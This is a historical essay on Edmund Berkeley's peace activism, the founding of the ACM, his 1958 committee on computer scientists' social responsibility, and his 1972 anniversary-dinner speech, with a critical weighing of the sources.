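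Longo describes Berkeley as a member of the national board of SANE, the National Committee for Sane Nuclear Policy, in 1959. He probably represented Boston there. SANE's *Toward a sane nuclear policy* (1960), the programme for a rally at Madison Square Garden on 19 May 1960, lists him after the directors, as one of eight representatives of local committees. Eleanor Roosevelt was one of the rally's chairmen. *Biggest peace rally in decade in New York* (Light, 1960) put the attendance at nearly 20,000 and reported that the crowd booed President Eisenhower.

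The programme also thanks Henry Abrams, who had helped organise the rally. Senator Thomas Dodd's internal security subcommittee had questioned Abrams about communist ties. He refused to answer, and when he would not tell Cousins either, Cousins removed him. The Federation of American Scientists reported that on 21 June the same subcommittee ordered Pauling to name the scientists who had helped him circulate a petition against nuclear testing. The petition had 11,021 signatures from scientists in 49 countries.

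That November SANE's national committee ended the charters of its New York groups and set up neighbourhood committees in their place. The Harvard Crimson later quoted Cousins as saying that SANE barred from membership communists and anyone else who was not free to judge other countries by the standards they applied to the United States. The historian H. Stuart Hughes, a SANE sponsor, said the senators wanted to discredit the whole peace movement by linking it to communism.

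Cousins had a reasonable case. A group that asks both superpowers to disarm will persuade hardly anyone if people think some of its members take instructions from one of them. SANE was also a private body, and the people it excluded lost their membership but not their livelihood. But to apply the rule, its leaders had to question members about their politics and their friends, much as the investigators did, and they did so under pressure from a senator. Berkeley might have had trouble satisfying the rule, given what he had told his classmates about Russian intentions.

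He wrote to both Cousins and Pauling during the dispute. The archivists write in SNAC that the controversy is "well reflected" in this correspondence, but they do not summarise it. Oregon State University, which holds Pauling's papers, lists a separate file on the "clash between Edmund C. Berkeley and SANE" in 1960–1961. The conflicts inside SANE were still going on in the summer of 1961, when Pauling discussed how they had started in *Letter from Linus Pauling to Chester Carlson* (1961). Berkeley most likely opposed the exclusions, since he had complained about guilt by association five years earlier and the file's title describes a quarrel with SANE itself.

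Berkeley had been publishing the newsletter of SANE's Greater Boston branch. Later he published one for the Boston Committee for Disarmament and Peace, so he seems to have moved his peace work out of SANE. He continued this work until he died in March 1988. In the last issue of his magazine that he contributed to, dated January–February 1988, he warned that every city in the United States and the Soviet Union was "a multiply-computerized target".

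## The conflict with the ACM

Berkeley's longest conflict was with the ACM, which he had started. It began in 1958 as a polite disagreement on a committee and became public in 1972 at a dinner in his honour.

### Founding the association

While still at Prudential, Berkeley wanted a way to keep up with computing. He first set up a committee on calculating machinery within the Life Office Management Association, an insurers' trade body, but found it too narrow. On 25 June 1947 he sent out a notice proposing an "Eastern Association for Computing Machinery". It quoted Samuel Caldwell of MIT, who had appealed for the free exchange of information at a Harvard symposium that January. According to Akera's *Edmund Berkeley and the Origins of ACM*, Caldwell was unhappy about the military secrecy surrounding a rival MIT project that was overshadowing his own.

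Longo (2007), in *ACM established to develop communication about computing*, describes most computer scientists of the time as unaware of their colleagues' projects. Akera adds a commercial motive, since Berkeley was planning to become a consultant and needed to know what everyone was building.

Samuel Williams, who had led the engineering of Bell's relay computers, objected that Berkeley was too junior to start an association and that the field was too small to need one. He still asked to be included. By August, 175 people from 64 organisations had expressed interest, and the association first met at Columbia University on 15 September. The members elected the mathematician John Curtiss president, and Berkeley volunteered to be secretary. Under the constitution he helped to draft, the governing Council chose the secretary, and he kept the post for six years.

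The association held its first national meeting that December at the Army's Ballistic Research Laboratories in Maryland. Military computing was therefore part of the ACM from the beginning, and Berkeley would have had little basis for complaining later that the society had gradually become involved in it.

### The editorials and the locksmith

In a 1962 book, Berkeley described how his campaign began. He reprinted two of its chapters in 1976 in his magazine, which he had renamed *Computers and People*. Until the end of 1957, he wrote, people in the field more or less assumed that computers were a great benefit to humanity. Then the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, and a Mrs P. Cammer of Long Island refused to subscribe to the magazine because she thought computers were, on the whole, more of a curse than a blessing. Berkeley published her letter. In January 1958, writing as Neil Macdonald,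 he asked his readers whether computers were a curse or a blessing, and in February he called for a general discussion in an editorial, "Cooperation in Horror".

In April Berkeley sent a ballot to some 18,000 computer people, asking whether the magazine should discuss social responsibility or stick to technical subjects. In the first two weeks 118 voted for discussion and 83 against, and by September the count was about 250 to 140. Longo writes in the 2013 draft that about half of those who responded did not think the subject was their concern. That is too high for the ballot, since about 36% voted no. However, only about 2% of the recipients had voted, and those who cared about the subject were probably more likely to vote. Berkeley later wrote that the vote settled the question for the magazine. But he had told readers in May that a magazine should raise important subjects even if hardly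 anyone voted for them, so he would probably have carried on whatever the result.

The parable of the locksmith is the best-known part of the campaign. The 2013 draft dates it to May 1958 in the text and to January in a note. May is correct, since the parable appears in that month's issue of *Computers and Automation* (1958), in an article by "Macdonald" that replies to readers' objections. One reader had written that computer scientists were as unqualified in the social sciences as anyone else. Berkeley answered that a mathematician could usually start doing good work on a new problem after a few days. His example was estimating how the spread of nuclear weapons raises the probability of war, which he considered a simple calculation, although it is simple only after somebody has supplied the probabilities, which depend on politics.

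Another reader, Herbert Keller, thought that computer scientists had no responsibilities beyond those of all scientists and citizens. In the parable Berkeley wrote in reply, a stranger asks a skilled locksmith to make a key to a safe. The stranger will not say whose safe it is and insists on a blindfold, but he promises good pay and interesting scientific problems. The locksmith accepts, telling himself that the stranger would otherwise hire someone else. After several years he opens the safe. Some weeks later he reads in the newspaper that it held a guidance mechanism for flying weapons, with which the stranger can destroy any person or city, and that the stranger now demands the world's obedience.

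Berkeley asked four questions about this story, of which the 2013 draft gives only the last three.

1. Is the story impossible? He thought it agreed at many points with history.
2. Was the stranger a criminal? Yes, because the Nuremberg tribunal had established that aggressive war is a crime, and that nobody can escape blame by pleading orders.
3. Could the locksmith have recognised him as a criminal?
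4. Did the locksmith do right?

He answered the last two together. He wrote that a locksmith is required by law to make sure a customer has the right to open a safe, and must check more carefully when the contents are more valuable. He compared the locksmith to the people who make the warheads, rocket motors and guidance systems for nuclear missiles. Berkeley suggested that they judge a country by objective tests, such as whether it has bases around its rival, is expanding its forces, and has an economy that could function without preparing for war.

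The parable makes a good case for a duty to ask questions, but a much weaker one that the answer will be damning. Most Americans who worked on missiles believed they were preventing an aggressive war. Berkeley's tests cannot easily show that they were wrong, because a country that fears attack will also expand its forces and look for bases near its enemy.

Berkeley also doesn't answer the locksmith's excuse that someone else would open the safe if he refused. He wrote that the computer scientist has a special responsibility because "without him the safe cannot be opened". This is true of computer scientists as a group, but if one of them resigns, an employer can usually hire another. Not wanting to take part in the work may be reason enough to resign, but stopping it would require much of the profession to act together.

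The article ends with a stronger argument, which does not depend on anyone being a criminal. Berkeley imagined four computer scientists. The first works on early-warning radar, purely for defence. The second works on missiles that shoot down missiles, which seems no worse. The third works on intercontinental missiles that his country will launch only in retaliation. The fourth works on poison gas that his country will use only if the enemy does. Each step looks small, but together they produce a system in which a faulty computer can start a war that kills at least 20 million people. Berkeley called this fallacy "the argument of the beard", a name he took from a logic textbook. Nobody can say how many whiskers make a beard, but there is still a difference between having one and not.

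In September Berkeley asked the editors of 92 trade and technical magazines whether they would print discussion of scientists' social responsibility. In December he announced that 60% of those who replied would do so at least occasionally, and called this "unexpected". The title of his news release mentions 50 magazines. If that was the number of replies, about 30 editors, a third of those he had asked, said yes. Their answers were about what they would print rather than what they had printed.

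### The committee of 1958

On 2 June 1958 Berkeley wrote to the ACM's secretary, Jack Moshman, to propose a committee. He wanted it to consider whether computer scientists had a special responsibility like the one atomic scientists had accepted, and to recommend useful new applications, such as reducing unemployment in the recession at the time. Nine days later the Council authorised the president to appoint the committee. Its members were Saul Gorn of the University of Pennsylvania, who chaired it, Arvid Jacobson of Wayne State University, Mel Shader of IBM, and Berkeley. The 2013 draft quotes their letters at length.

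Gorn raised the main difficulty on 17 September, before they had met. He wrote that questions of patriotism would arise because many ACM members did government work. He himself thought that the association had "a purely scientific function" and that scientists should discover what computers could do, however others might use their findings.

Gorn's position makes good sense as a rule for the society, but less as a rule for individual scientists. People joined the ACM for its journals and meetings and had not agreed to let it speak for them on defence. But a society can help its members think about the uses of their work without telling them what to conclude.

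Berkeley replied with a draft definition of desirable applications as those that save effort, extend knowledge or increase happiness, and do not lead to widespread death, unemployment, poverty or loss of democratic freedoms. This test is so demanding that the billing machine he once recommended to Prudential might have failed it if every insurer had adopted the machine. He also asked the committee to discuss loyalty to one's country and loyalty to the United Nations, since the ACM had members in Canada, England and elsewhere. He supported this request with a warning about thermonuclear war that he had already quoted in his May article.

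Jacobson agreed that the ACM should discuss how people used computers, as long as it relied on persuasion, not dictates. But he thought one could speak of loyalty to the United Nations only after accepting loyalty to one's community and country. Since computers were so closely tied to national defence, he regarded the ACM as a national body first and wanted to keep the subject out of any resolution.

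When the committee met in Philadelphia on 1 October, somebody objected that computer scientists could not prevent weapons, because people would make them with or without computers. Berkeley replied that any question people could solve without a computer was "trivial". By contrast, he said, a machine that decided what a person should read would have serious social consequences, even though it hardly "computed". It would hold a description of the person's needs and interests and select information to match. Nobody had built such a machine, and his description is a good forecast of modern recommendation systems, but it does not answer the objection about weapons. Berkeley had given a better answer in his letter of 22 September, which pointed out that intercontinental missiles do not work without computer scientists.

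Jacobson complained that Berkeley's six pages of notes overestimated how far others accepted the problem, and sent in two pages of his own. Gorn, Shader and Berkeley met again on 25 October at IBM's offices on Madison Avenue and asked Shader to draft a statement. The committee finished its report on 19 November.

### What the committee asked for

Berkeley reprinted the full text in *Computers and Automation* (1961). The committee found that a computer person has responsibilities to the profession, the employer, the country and mankind, and cannot rightly:

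- ignore them;
- delegate them, for example by following an employer's orders without considering whether they are moral (someone who disagrees must argue, resign or both);
- neglect to think about how his special role can benefit or harm society;
- avoid choosing when they conflict.

The committee's examples of desirable applications were solving traffic problems, translating scientific texts, and research on cancer and mental illness. Its example of an undesirable application came from William Pickering, the head of the Jet Propulsion Laboratory. Pickering predicted that a radar set, a telephone circuit, and a computer would decide to destroy an enemy nation, and that anyone who wanted to check the calculations would be too late.

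Longo writes in the 2013 draft that the committee "clearly singled out missile guidance systems" as undesirable. But Pickering was describing a machine that decides to launch, and an engineer could reject such a machine and still design guidance for missiles that people launch. The committee came closer to Berkeley's view when it said it was wrong to help apply computers to "the extermination of millions of people". Yet someone who believed in deterrence could have signed even that statement, on the grounds that the missiles existed to prevent extermination. This vagueness may explain how Jacobson and Berkeley could both sign the report.

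The committee made four modest recommendations. It asked the Council to let it publish the report without committing the ACM, to encourage discussion in print, to approve forums at ACM meetings, and to keep the committee on stand-by. The Council received the report informally on 4 December and tabled it, saying there had not been enough time to study it. On 24 December, Berkeley complained that the report was "bottled up".

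The report became public on 7 January 1959, and Berkeley printed it in his February issue. According to *Computers and Automation* (1959), the Council formally accepted it in San Francisco on 4 March, after defeating a motion to discharge the committee. One Council member, the British computer pioneer Maurice Wilkes, had warned that material on social responsibility might lead some foreign authorities to treat the ACM's publications differently, for example in the post. The magazine dismissed this as far-fetched. That same week in San Francisco, *The social responsibility of engineers and scientists* (Wood, 1959) addressed the subject at a conference that the ACM ran jointly with two engineering societies.

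The ACM therefore gave the committee most of what it had asked for. The committee later arranged sessions at two annual meetings, but by May 1961 it had not sent the Council another report. Berkeley had permission to talk about the subject. The ACM took no position on weapons, and the committee had agreed not to seek one.

### A false alarm and the case for deterrence

In the 1961 issue, Berkeley acknowledged that some computer people who worked on defence had questioned the report. He wrote that many of them were working "loyally and patriotically" on weapons that would make aggression look like a very bad idea to any rational enemy. This is the most serious objection to his campaign, because if the weapons prevent a war, building them may save lives and resigning may make war more likely.

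His best reply was that deterrence cannot prevent an accident. He soon had an example: on 5 October 1960, computers at the early-warning station in Thule, Greenland, reported missiles coming over the horizon from the Soviet Union. The radar had detected the moon, and Berkeley repeated the explanation from *Reader's Digest* that the system had divided the moon's distance by 3,000 miles and reported the remainder as the range. For a moon 239,200 miles away, subtracting 79 × 3,000 miles leaves 2,200 miles, a plausible distance for a missile.

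Roy Slemon, the Canadian air marshal in command that day, doubted the report within half a minute. No other radar line had detected anything, and the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, was in New York. The Thule alarm is good evidence that the machines could make the kind of mistake Berkeley feared. It is also evidence against Pickering's prediction, since a person did have time to check. How reassuring this is depends on how often such alarms occur. If they carried a 1% chance of war each year, the chance of war over fifty years would be 1 − 0.99⁵⁰, or about 39%.

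### The anniversary dinner

In August 1972 the ACM celebrated its twenty-fifth anniversary with a dinner at the Sheraton Hotel in Boston. It honoured two founders: Franz Alt, who spoke on "Reflections", and Berkeley, who spoke on "Horizons". Some members had urged the organisers to keep Berkeley off the programme, and nobody had seen his speech in advance.

Berkeley spoke for less than seven minutes. He accused the ACM of "gross neglect of responsibility" for having no committees investigating whether applications of computers were good or evil. He predicted that mankind would be extinct in 500 years, mentioned nuclear weapons and carbon dioxide in the atmosphere, and proposed an association for the prevention of doomsday. He said the use of computers in Vietnam made him ashamed to belong to the field. He told people who worked on military uses of computers to leave their jobs, and accused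 Honeywell by name of "atrocity engineering" for designing antipersonnel bombs. Several prominent members walked out.

The charge of neglect is striking because the ACM had once had such a committee, with Berkeley on it, and had voted to keep it on stand-by. By 1972 it was evidently no longer active. The advice to resign was close to what all four members had signed in 1958. But if Longo is right that Berkeley condemned everyone in the room who worked for a company making weapons for Vietnam, he went much further. Honeywell also made ordinary business computers, and a programmer who worked on those had no part in designing bombs. Condemning that programmer was not very different from the guilt by association that Berkeley had complained about people promoting in 1955.

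### The witnesses

Most of the detail comes from Eric Weiss, who had a clear view of the dinner as its toastmaster. In his 1995 biographical entry for the IEEE Computer Society, Weiss wrote that several prominent members left, all from the firms and military agencies that Berkeley had attacked, but he did not name them. He named Grace Hopper as the leader of the walkout in a 2005 article, 33 years after the dinner and 13 years after her death. According to the citations in the 2013 draft, the accusation against Honeywell and the prediction of extinction also come from that article.

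Jim Adams's obituary of Berkeley, which the ACM's own journal published in 1988, supports the main story. In the passage that Longo quotes, Adams describes Berkeley attacking nearly all his favourite targets "with great vigor" and people leaving in the middle. He adds that nobody was surprised at who left, but does not name them. *Computerworld* is the only source from the time. Its headline on 23 August 1972, "ACM Blasted for 'Neglect'", confirms that the association was accused. A note in the 2013 draft also appears to credit the newspaper with a description of the walkout, but the words are from Weiss's 1995 entry.

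The speech and the walkout are therefore well supported, but Weiss is the only source for Hopper's leading part. Her role is plausible because she was a naval reserve officer and had found Berkeley irritating since their time at Harvard. Chapter 1 of the 2013 draft opens with her turning her back on him as "a stream of people" leaves, which is more dramatic than Weiss's account of "several prominent members" leaving. Weiss also recalled proposing a toast to Berkeley as the founder of the ACM, which everyone still in the room drank.

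Weiss wrote in 1995 that the ACM "never publicly referred to his speech in any way". This cannot be literally true, because the obituary had discussed the speech seven years earlier. He may have meant that the ACM's officers never responded, which would fit his memory of their embarrassment. The ACM has since also published Longo's biography.

### Other computer people against the war

Others shared Berkeley's objection to military computing. *Computing history & social activism* (Engebretson, 2016) introduces a talk by the archivist Arvid Nelsen about Berkeley and a group called Computer People for Peace, whose March 1969 newsletter discussed the computer industry's part in the Vietnam War. *From closed world discourse to digital utopianism* (Finn and DuPont, 2020) reports that the group organised nationally and later influenced some members of Computer Professionals for Social Responsibility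 (CPSR).

By 1976 Berkeley seems to have lowered his expectations of the profession. In an editorial in *Computers and People*, he wrote that nobody now expected a "computer professional" to have a special responsibility to society, any more than they expected a criminal's lawyer to see that the client was punished. He hoped such people would become "information engineers", who would answer to society as bridge builders do. The same issue reprinted the locksmith parable under his own name, with a note by "Neil Macdonald" recommending it as food for thought.

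CPSR began in 1981 as a mailing list among computer scientists at Xerox's Palo Alto research centre who feared nuclear war. They formed their own organisation, modelled partly on Physicians for Social Responsibility, and relied mainly on their technical expertise. When President Reagan proposed an automatic defence against missiles in 1983, they argued that its software was likely to contain errors. Their argument was much closer to Berkeley's 1958 argument about accidents than to his 1972 speech. Finn and DuPont found that CPSR's members still debated whether to oppose such weapons as morally wrong or only on technical grounds.
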